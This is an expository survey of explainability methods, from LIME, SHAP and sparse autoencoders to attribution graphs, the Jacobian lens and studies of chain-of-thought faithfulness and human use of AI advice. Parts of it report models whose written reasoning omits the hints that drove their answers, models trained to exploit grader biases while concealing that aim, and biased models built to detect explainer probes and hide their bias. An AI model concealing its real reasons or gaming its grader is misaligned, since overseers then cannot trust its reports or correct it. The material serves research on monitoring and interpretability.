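LIME, the method that gave the rejected applicant a weighted sum of reasons, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To explain a model *f* at a case *x*, it looks for the simple model *g* that minimizes

*L*(*f*, *g*, π<sub>x</sub>) + Ω(*g*)

The term Ω(*g*) penalizes complexity, for example by forbidding *g* to use more than ten inputs. The other term measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*:

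*L* = Σ π<sub>x</sub>(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))²,  where π<sub>x</sub>(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²)

Each *z* is an altered copy of the case, and *z′* is the same copy described in terms a person can read, such as which words a text contains. *D* is the copy's distance from the original, and σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. If σ is 1, a copy at distance 1 gets a weight of 0.37 and a copy at distance 2 gets 0.02.

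The choice of σ can change the explanation. Suppose a network scores an applicant 0.7 if she owes between $18,000 and $22,000, and 0.4 if she owes less. She owes $20,000. LIME shows that debt makes no difference if only copies within $1,000 of her debt count, but that it matters a lot if copies within $10,000 count. Each explanation is accurate for its range, but an applicant who could repay $5,000 needs the one for the wider range.

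Some of LIME's errors have simpler causes. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that random sampling makes its explanations uncertain, though using more copies would reduce this uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that their method cannot explain some behaviour. If a model calls every sepia photograph "retro", no list of important patches can explain why, because the colour is everywhere in the image. They suggest measuring how well *g* fits the copies and reporting the result to the user.

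LIME can still find real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to examine a program that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program was right on 94 percent of new posts, which gave no sign of a problem, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism.

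### Dividing the credit for an output

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In their method, SHAP, the players are the model's inputs. Let *v*(*S*) be the output when only the inputs in the set *S* have their real values. Out of *d* inputs, which together form the set *N*, input *i* receives

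φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S ⊆ N∖{i}</sub> [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The bracket on the right is the change in output when *i* joins *S*. The fraction averages those changes over every order in which the inputs could join. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the credit has a certain set of desirable properties. Computing the credit exactly for the bank's sixty inputs would require evaluating about a billion billion combinations, so programs estimate it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reviews the methods.

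The formula doesn't specify values for the inputs outside *S*. A model needs a value for every input, so the explainer has to fill these in, often from a comparison case called a *baseline*.

Suppose a bank lends only to people who have both a job and savings. If 1 means having something and 0 means lacking it, the decision is *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂, where *x*₁ is the job and *x*₂ the savings. An applicant with both is the case (1, 1), and she gets the loan. The table shows the output for each set of real values, with the rest filled in from one of two baselines:

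| Inputs with their real values | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Job | 0 | 1 |
| Savings | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With baseline (0, 0), the job contributes 0 if it is added first and 1 if it is added after the savings, so its average contribution is one half. The savings also average one half. With baseline (0, 1), the job contributes 1 in either order and the savings contribute 0, so the job gets all the credit.

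Both calculations are correct. The even split explains why she got the loan when someone with neither a job nor savings would not. The other result compares her with someone who has savings but no job. If she wants to know whether she can safely spend her savings, giving them zero credit would mislead her, because the bank would have refused her without them. If the inputs can take values between 0 and 1, LIME's weighted sum, fitted close to (1, 1), is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1. This gives each input a weight of 1, which describes the effect of small changes.

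The division of credit is ambiguous even though anyone can read this bank's rule. Opacity therefore can't be the cause, and a built-in explanation that divided credit would be ambiguous too.

Correlated inputs cause further trouble. Suppose a network uses only applicants' postcodes and refuses everyone from one district. Half of all applicants live there, and they are exactly the people with heavy debts. An explainer could handle missing values by averaging the network's output over real applicants who match the known values. For a refused applicant, the average starts at 0.5 and rises to 1, meaning refusal, once either her postcode or her debts are known. Each input gets a credit of 0.25, although the network never uses debt. If the explainer instead draws the missing values independently of the known ones, her postcode gets 0.5 and her debts get 0. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive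 Feature Attribution*, point out that the two methods agree only when the inputs are independent of each other.

An auditor who wants to know what the network uses would want the independent draws, but these include people who don't exist, such as residents of that district with no debts. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built biased models that could detect such artificial cases and give unbiased outputs for them, which hid the bias from both explainers.

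### Three results against attribution

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested methods that colour the pixels of an image by their importance to a network. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. If a map shows what the network has learned, this should change it. When they randomized the upper layers, maps from a method called Guided Backpropagation barely changed and looked much like the output of a program that traces edges. Simpler maps based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel, passed the check, so the result discredits particular methods rather than all of them.

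Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) later criticized this check in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They showed that a meaningless map can score very well because it changes so much. They also showed that randomizing the upper layers leaves strong signals from the lower ones in place, so even a good map should still look somewhat as it did before. A map that fails the check is still suspect, but passing is weak evidence that a map is faithful.

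Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, used six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on the same predictions and found that the methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Most data scientists who encountered these disagreements had no principled way to resolve them.

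Sarpong and Commey reply that asking which method is correct usually makes no sense until someone has specified the comparison. Every attribution depends on assumptions, such as a baseline or the size of a neighbourhood, which they want researchers to report. Their reply addresses disagreement between methods that measure different things, as with the applicant's job and savings, but not disagreement between two runs of LIME caused by random sampling.

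The most general negative result comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They prove that certain methods can do no better than random guessing when a user tries to infer how a model behaves. The theorems assume that:

- the method is *complete*, meaning that the credits add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output
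- it is *linear*, meaning that the credits for a sum of models are the sums of their credits
- the model could be any of a rich class of functions, as a neural network could
- the user has only the credits to go on.

SHAP and another popular method, Integrated Gradients, are both complete and linear. An example with a single input shows why this is a problem. Suppose the input has a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, and that one model computes *f*(*t*) = *t* while another computes *f*(*t*) = 3*t* − 2*t*². Both outputs rise from 0 to 1, so any complete method must give the input a credit of 1 in each model. But raising the input slightly above 1 increases the first model's output and decreases the second's, so someone who sees only the credit can't tell which way the output will move.

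Sarpong and Commey overstate the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues when they say that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable demands. LIME, for example, falls outside the theorems because its weights don't have to add up to a particular total. As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out, which is itself a way of explaining a model afterwards.

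### Dictionaries of features

Methods that work only from inputs and outputs can't show what happens in between. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out the steps inside a trained network. One obstacle is that a network represents more features than it has units, so a single unit may respond to several unrelated concepts (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, 2026).

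A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them. Researchers leave the language model unchanged and train a small extra network on the hidden states *h* of one layer. It converts each *h* into a much longer list *a*, then tries to rebuild *h* from that list:

*a* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁),  *ĥ* = *W*₂*a* + *b*₂

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. In the basic version, training minimizes ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λΣ|*a*<sub>j</sub>|, which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes using many entries at once. Each entry is a feature, which a person or another model names by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

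The difference between *h* and *ĥ* can matter a great deal. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (OpenAI, 2024) reports training a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. When the researchers replaced the real states with the rebuilt ones, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

The names given to features also need checking. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, applied Adebayo's idea to language models with random weights. The dictionaries produced features that seemed about as easy to interpret as those from trained models. A feature with a sensible name may therefore reflect patterns in the text and be weak evidence of what the model has learned.

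### Attribution graphs

In March 2025 Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which join features into a diagram of how a model produced one output. The method works as follows:

1. Researchers train a dictionary to imitate the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. Each feature reads from one layer and can affect all later ones.
2. For a given prompt, they substitute the features for those parts. They keep the model's attention, which moves information between tokens, fixed at its original values, and add error terms so that the output matches exactly.
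3. With attention fixed, they can calculate how strongly each feature contributes to every later one.
4. They remove weak connections and group related features by hand, which leaves an *attribution graph*.
5. They change features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

In one case, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from Dallas through a group of features for Texas to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. An explanation of the model's reasoning that was merely plausible could easily have failed this test.

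Such graphs explain only part of what a model does. On a smaller model, the best dictionary, used without error terms, predicted the same next token as the original model in about half of cases. The researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples came from the successes. The graphs also don't show why attention moved information from one place to another, because the method takes the attention values as given.

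### Words a model is ready to use

Training a dictionary is expensive. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a cheaper tool, the *Jacobian lens*, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer ℓ they calculate

*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final, t′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ, t</sub>

*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> is a table showing how a tiny change to the hidden state at one token affects the final hidden state at that token and later ones, averaged over many positions in a thousand texts. Multiplying a hidden state by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> and then applying the model's output layer gives a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

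Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues with 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer to match 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

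The researchers also checked whether the lens finds the part of a representation that affects the model's answer, or only one of many places where a concept is stored. They built representations of the intermediate concepts without the lens and split each into a part the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28 percent of trials, and in 6 percent when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the readable part.

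Another experiment shows why reading the lens isn't enough on its own. While Sonnet 4.5 processed a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model name the wrong language, but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish. An observer who assumed from the lens that "Spanish" produced the continuation would have been wrong.

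In an invited commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports that he and his students reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model, and that he found the evidence from swaps compelling (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). But he expects many false positives and considers the lens better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them. He also doubts some experiments in which removing a concept changed a longer piece of writing, because the removal might only have stopped the model from using certain words.

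Later studies identify limits to what the lens can show. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it mainly reads single tokens. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that it favours directions in which small changes grow consistently through the network, so the model may be using a concept that isn't on the list. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, interpret the readings as averages over expected future outputs and propose a correction that recovers intermediate concepts better.

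The results also don't carry over to every model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examined models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Asking one of these models about a concept did not make the lens rank that concept above comparison concepts. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found the lens more useful for reading the small model Minerva-7B than for changing its behaviour.

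*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) identifies a more serious limit for monitoring. The lens might show "user", "model" and "deceive", but those words fit both a user deceiving the model and a model deceiving the user. The study tested whether the representations the lens reads determine how the model assigns these roles, and found no causal effect. In two of the three models, steering along the same directions did change the model's statements about the roles. The lens can therefore show what a model is likely to report about who did what to whom, without showing how it works that out.

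### Faults of a method and faults of the approach

Many of these failures are specific to particular methods. LIME relies on random sampling, Guided Backpropagation is insensitive to the upper layers, and the Jacobian lens is limited to a vocabulary of single tokens. Failing to disclose a baseline is a fault in how people use attribution, and it would also mislead them about a readable model.

The swaps also show that an explanation made afterwards can be true to the model. Gao and colleagues count an explanation as built in if its parts are part of the model's computation, so that changing one directly changes the output. Texas in the attribution graph and "spider" in the lens nearly meet that test, although nobody designed either into the model.

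Explaining a model afterwards leaves the unexplained part unreadable. If a summary of the bank's three rules omits one, a reader can find the omission by checking the list. If an attribution graph omits a cause, the cause may be hidden in an error term that nobody can interpret. Steerling-8B's residual has the same problem, so building in named concepts solves the problem only if nothing can bypass them. Researchers can at least measure the size of an error term, but a small one can still decide a close case.

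Tests on networks with a known hidden fault would show how serious this is. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of an automated grader, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and neither word appeared in an older lens that skips the Jacobian. But Gurnee and colleagues knew what to look for, and Nanda warns that such training may make the implanted aim more prominent in the model than it would be in an ordinary one.

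A stricter test would not tell the teams which models had a fault. Researchers could train several loan networks, make some of them depend on postcodes in a few districts, and train readable models with the same dependence and similar accuracy. Each team would use one explainer to predict how a model would respond to changes the team had not yet tried. All teams would answer the same questions with the same baseline, and the networks without the fault would reveal false alarms. If teams predicted a network's responses well with one explainer but not with another, the problem would lie in the weaker explainer. If every explainer failed on the networks, even with full access to their internals and ample computing power, while teams succeeded with the readable models, that would be evidence against the general approach of explaining afterwards.

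## Whether the written reasoning of language models counts as explanation

Language models write accounts of their own reasoning, and many researchers treat these as explanations without using an outside explainer such as LIME. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which argues against this practice, estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that use chains of thought also treat them as a way to make a model interpretable. Of the 42 medical papers, 16 did so.

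Unlike a post-hoc explanation, a chain of thought comes before the answer. A language model writes one token at a time and computes each token from all the text so far, including what it has already written. Suppose the bank uses a language model to make its loan decisions. For the applicant with debts of $20,000, the model writes "Her debts are 50 percent of her income, which is above the limit" and then "Refuse". The model computed the refusal from text that included the sentence about debts, so that sentence may have helped cause the refusal. If the applicant asks the next day why she was refused, the model's reply comes too late to have caused the refusal, so it is a post-hoc explanation like the bank's letter.

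### How a model described an addition

Such a reply can be far from the truth, even for a small sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to follow Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once, one to estimate the sum and the other to work out its last digit. If the estimate is in the low or middle nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

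When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method that children learn at school, including carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this mismatch arises because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without those examples. Its reply justifies the answer, since carrying the 1 does show that 95 is correct, but it is not a faithful account of how the model reached it. The people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments made a similar mistake when they gave the usual cause of such behaviour instead of the real one.

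Reasoning that comes before the answer can also be false. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 as a step in a problem, the researchers found features for the square root of 64, which matched its written reasoning. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation that the researchers found no sign of. If the prompt hinted at the final answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote steps that would lead to that answer. The tracing method captures only part of what the model computes, so the missing calculation is weaker evidence of false reasoning than the backward reasoning is.

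### The hint test

Tracing takes hours of work even for a short prompt. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) adds that a model's true reasoning may be too complex to establish. Researchers therefore often plant a cause that they know about and check whether the model's text mentions it:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say B.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
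3. They keep only the cases in which the answer switches to C, because there the hint very probably made the difference.
4. They count how many of the kept chains of thought acknowledge the hint. That share is the model's faithfulness rate.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 on two reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives their rates as 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

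Young repeated the test on twelve openly available models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. Rates for single models ran from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models did not do consistently better. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

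| What the hint claims | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this answer as the key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The models were least likely to mention the kinds of influence a user might exert in ordinary conversation by citing an authority or an earlier answer.

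DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 percent in one study and 74.8 percent in the other, but this does not show that models became much more faithful between the two. Young thinks the difference probably reflects more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledging a hint. Even on the same texts, a second way of judging them raised Young's overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. Comparing models within one study is more informative than any single rate. In every version of the test, some chains of thought left out something that changed the answer.

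### When the text leaves something out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an account can omit a cause and still be true in what it does say. A few sentences can't describe everything a network does in parallel. They ran the hint test on three small models, where it classed at least 80 percent of the chains of thought as unfaithful, and then examined the same texts in other ways.

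One check was to replace the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the text must have contributed to it. Another was to adjust the model's weights so that it unlearned a single reasoning step, and see whether the answer changed. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the texts that could be examined contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. Results for the other models were mixed, and the share for Gemma 3 4B was much lower.

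Zaman and Srivastava also gave each model more chances to mention the hint. For the professor's opinion, the probability that at least one of sixteen attempts mentioned it came close to 0.9 for Gemma but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. A high score doesn't mean that a single explanation, which is all a loan applicant gets, is likely to mention the hint. A model that mentioned it in only 13 percent of its attempts would score about 0.89, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. For hints in data tags or visual marks, extra attempts hardly helped, and Zaman and Srivastava accept that this looks like real unfaithfulness.

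Their most useful finding is that a hint can affect a model's answer partly through written reasoning that never mentions the hint. Suppose a loan applicant's file includes a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. The bank's model writes three sentences about her debts and refuses the loan. Without those sentences it would have granted the loan, so they helped produce the decision. But without the note it would have written about her steady job instead, and the applicant never learns about the note, which she would most want to contest. Whether the reasoning contributes to the answer and whether it discloses what shaped the reasoning are therefore separate questions.

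### Tasks that need the text

Most hints in these tests are also very easy to use. A model can take in "the answer is C" without writing anything about it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that harder tasks are different because of how a transformer is built. Information moves up through a fixed stack of layers, and a model can only send a result from a late layer back to an early one by writing a token and reading it in again. If a problem takes 200 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, a model with 50 layers can't do them all in one pass, so some intermediate results have to appear in the text.

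Korbak and colleagues distinguish this *necessity* from a *propensity* to think out loud, which different training could remove. They don't claim that necessity guarantees a readable explanation. A model could in principle give words private meanings, although models trained on human writing tend to use words as people do. Some relevant reasoning might also be missing from the text.

The strongest evidence for the argument comes from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Researchers gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, together with a clue to the answer. Some clues took work to decipher. One was a note about a computer program in which the expected answer was the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. The researchers collected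 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not decipher without writing. Only three runs had text that plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned a clue.

That standard is lenient, however. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model passes if it writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7, even though the stated source is false. When the researchers checked only whether the text mentioned the clue, the models did not do so reliably, even with complex clues. Yet a second model that read the reasoning without seeing the clue detected 99.3 percent of the runs that had used one, and correctly cleared 96.2 percent of those that had not. The text was therefore very informative for an investigator who knew what to look for, but it would be less useful to someone who simply believed it. The unusual prompt that the researchers used to make the models rely on the clues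 may also have made them mention the clues more often.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested the same idea by altering one step in chains of thought that had led to correct answers, deleting everything after it and making the model continue. With Gemma 2 9B, changing a number or an operation in a school mathematics problem led to a wrong answer in only 3.9 percent of cases. The model usually continued to the right answer without commenting on the change. When they altered numbers in a harder arithmetic task, 64.5 percent of the continuations went wrong. The model's answers depended much more on the written steps when the task was hard for it than when it was easy.

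The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B but was weaker in a small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning, which followed the planted errors less often. All three models are small by current standards. Jia and Mu also limit their claim to whether the text constrains the answer, because following a planted error does not show that a model's text describes its internal computation.

How difficult a task is depends on the model, so a task that needs written steps this year may not need them next year. This is a reason not to rely on the argument for long. Šekrst (2026) argues in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* that a stronger model can often solve a problem internally and then write something like a press release about a decision it has already made.

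New designs could have the same effect sooner. Looped transformers, which reuse the same layers, can take more steps before they have to write anything. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of looped transformers in GPT-6 Astra alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until models reason in ways nobody can read.

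### Rewarding explanations for how they look

Developers could try to fix chains of thought that leave things out by training models to write better ones, but it is hard to decide what to reward. In *reinforcement learning*, a grader, usually another program, scores what the model produces, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the bank's developers have the grader check the reasoning as well as the decision, and deduct points whenever the reasoning relies on an applicant's postcode. The model can raise its score either by no longer using postcodes or by still using them but writing about debts instead. The grader can't tell the difference, so training may well produce the second result, which would make the explanations worse even though they look better to the developers.

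Training can reward a language model for written reasoning that pleases its reader. Rule-based programs don't have this problem, because nobody rewards their rule traces that way. Concept bottleneck models come closer to it because of leakage, in which a concept's value carries information beyond what its label describes. A language model writing free text has far more room to sound reasonable. Šekrst describes its written reasoning as a social object, shaped by what evaluators will accept as an explanation.

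Korbak and colleagues point out that the pressure can also be indirect. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answers to please people may change the reasoning too. Leaving the reasoning text alone doesn't guarantee that models will reveal what they relied on. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting hints, the models used the hints more but mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2 percent of the time.

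OpenAI's policy is to hide chains of thought from the graders used in reinforcement learning, so that training doesn't reward reasoning for looking good. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, the company disclosed that some graders had seen the reasoning by mistake. It found no clear loss of *monitorability*, meaning how well a reader of the text can detect misbehaviour, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agreed with the analysis. Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

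OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), released with GPT-6 Astra, reported that the model's reasoning had become less monitorable than its predecessor's. The company said that it still aims to preserve monitorability, and that the results show a need for ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought. The overview doesn't give a cause for the decline, so it isn't evidence that graders or a new design were responsible.

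The policy has a drawback for anyone who wants an explanation. If nobody may reward the reasoning for being clear or complete, it remains a set of working notes, and the user needs a separate account in the final answer, which developers do train to please people. Young searched for words related to the hints and found them in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. A keyword search is crude, and a short answer has less room for such details. Still, a user who saw only the answer would usually not have learned about the hint, even when the model had mentioned it in its reasoning.

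### Training models to describe their own computations

A safer reward would depend on whether the explanation is true. For that, developers need a source of correct explanations, and Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, obtained one from the methods that researchers use to study networks from outside. They trained models to answer three kinds of question:

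| Question | How the researchers obtained the correct answer |
|---|---|
| What kind of text activates this feature? | They searched for the description that best predicted where the feature was active |
| What would the output be if this hidden state were different? | They put in a hidden state from another prompt and ran the model |
| Would the answer change without this part of the prompt? | They removed that part and ran the model again |

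A feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" should be described as "city names". The question about removing part of the prompt resembles the hint test, except that the result becomes training data. A model that claims a hint made no difference is marked wrong if deleting the hint changes the answer, even if the claim sounds sensible.

Researchers tested whether a language model has an advantage in explaining itself. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to describe its own features, then tested it on features it had not seen in training. Its descriptions scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to the reference descriptions. The same model scored 40 without this training, and copying the description of the most similar known feature scored 59. On the same task, Qwen3 8B, a different model of the same size, scored 70, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored between 64 and 74 depending on how the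 researchers connected it to the smaller model. Close relatives of Llama 3.1 8B did as well as the original, at 77, so similar internals seem to help.

These scores depend on the quality of the reference descriptions, and a sensible name for a feature can be wrong. The answers about deleted text are more reliable, because anyone can repeat the deletion. The word "own" can also mislead, because Li and colleagues trained a copy of the model to explain the original, which they left unchanged. The copy is therefore a post-hoc explainer with unusually good access, and nothing it writes affects the original's decisions.

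### In which sense the reasoning is built in

A chain of thought is an explanation built in by use if the model needs it to reach the answer, much as agents can need one another's reasons. If the model would have given the same answer without it, the text only resembles such an explanation.

A language model's written reasoning is not built in by structure. A reader can check whether each sentence follows from the last, but the model gets from one to the next through layers of learned numbers, where the manager's note or the professor's hint can have an effect that the reader doesn't see. A developer or a law could also build the text in by requirement, obliging the system to deliver it with every decision, but at present this often isn't done. As Šekrst notes, some systems don't show users their raw reasoning at all, so a model can depend on an account that the applicant never sees.

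In METR's hard cases, neural networks wrote down the steps they needed, and a reader could follow them. This is enough to refute the broad claim by Nirenburg and colleagues, which Saba made more strongly, that systems based on machine learning can't explain themselves. Language models still lack the guarantee of faithfulness that came with MYCIN's rule trace.

A hybrid can recover part of that guarantee. Young describes a method called Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates a question into a short program and ordinary software runs it. The bank's model could write the applicant's debts, her income and the three rules as code, and running the code would produce the decision. The trace would faithfully show how the code reached the decision, but not how the model had arrived at the figures. Young adds that the method doesn't extend to open-ended questions that nobody can write as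 a program.

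## Whether explanations improve the work of people and machines

A faithful trace of a loan decision is worth producing only if it helps a person or another program make better decisions. If explanation is a core function of every intelligent system, as Omicini claims, such gains should be common. The trials of learned rules found both benefits and harms, but they tested how well people learned a task. Most people who see an AI system's explanations are instead weighing its advice to make a decision.

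### A readable model of apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed number and added up the results. Some people saw this formula and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either eight features or just two, bathrooms and floor area. All versions predicted the same price for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

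In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a small one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high.

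People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the opaque eight-feature version, although all of them would have done better by copying them. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a formula corrected the model's price less than people who didn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results.

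The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they heard about the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the fourth, half the participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more than those who saw no warning, and the formula made no significant difference to them. Among the other participants, the formula again made people worse at correcting the model. The warning therefore helped people catch the mistake more than the formula did. The participants were members of the public using one linear model, so specialists might behave differently.

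### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

Many earlier studies reported that explanations improve people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight, and in each one the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 percent of the time alone and 74.6 percent with an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone was right 87.0 percent of the time. On such a task, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their scores, even if it doesn't help them tell when the AI is wrong.

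Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of phrases highlighted by LIME or by one of the researchers. For the logic questions, it was a short argument that the researchers had written or condensed from a textbook.

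On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI alone 84 percent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89 percent. Those who also saw LIME's highlights for the recommended answer reached 88 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either.

The averages for the beer reviews and logic questions combine two opposite effects. Explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, possibly because most people could spot the AI's mistakes without help. The researchers also tried showing evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

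The harm probably wasn't due only to unfaithful explanations. The arguments for the logic questions had no connection to the AI's computation, but the same pattern appeared on the beer reviews, where LIME's highlights described the AI at least approximately.

### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured each effect by *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

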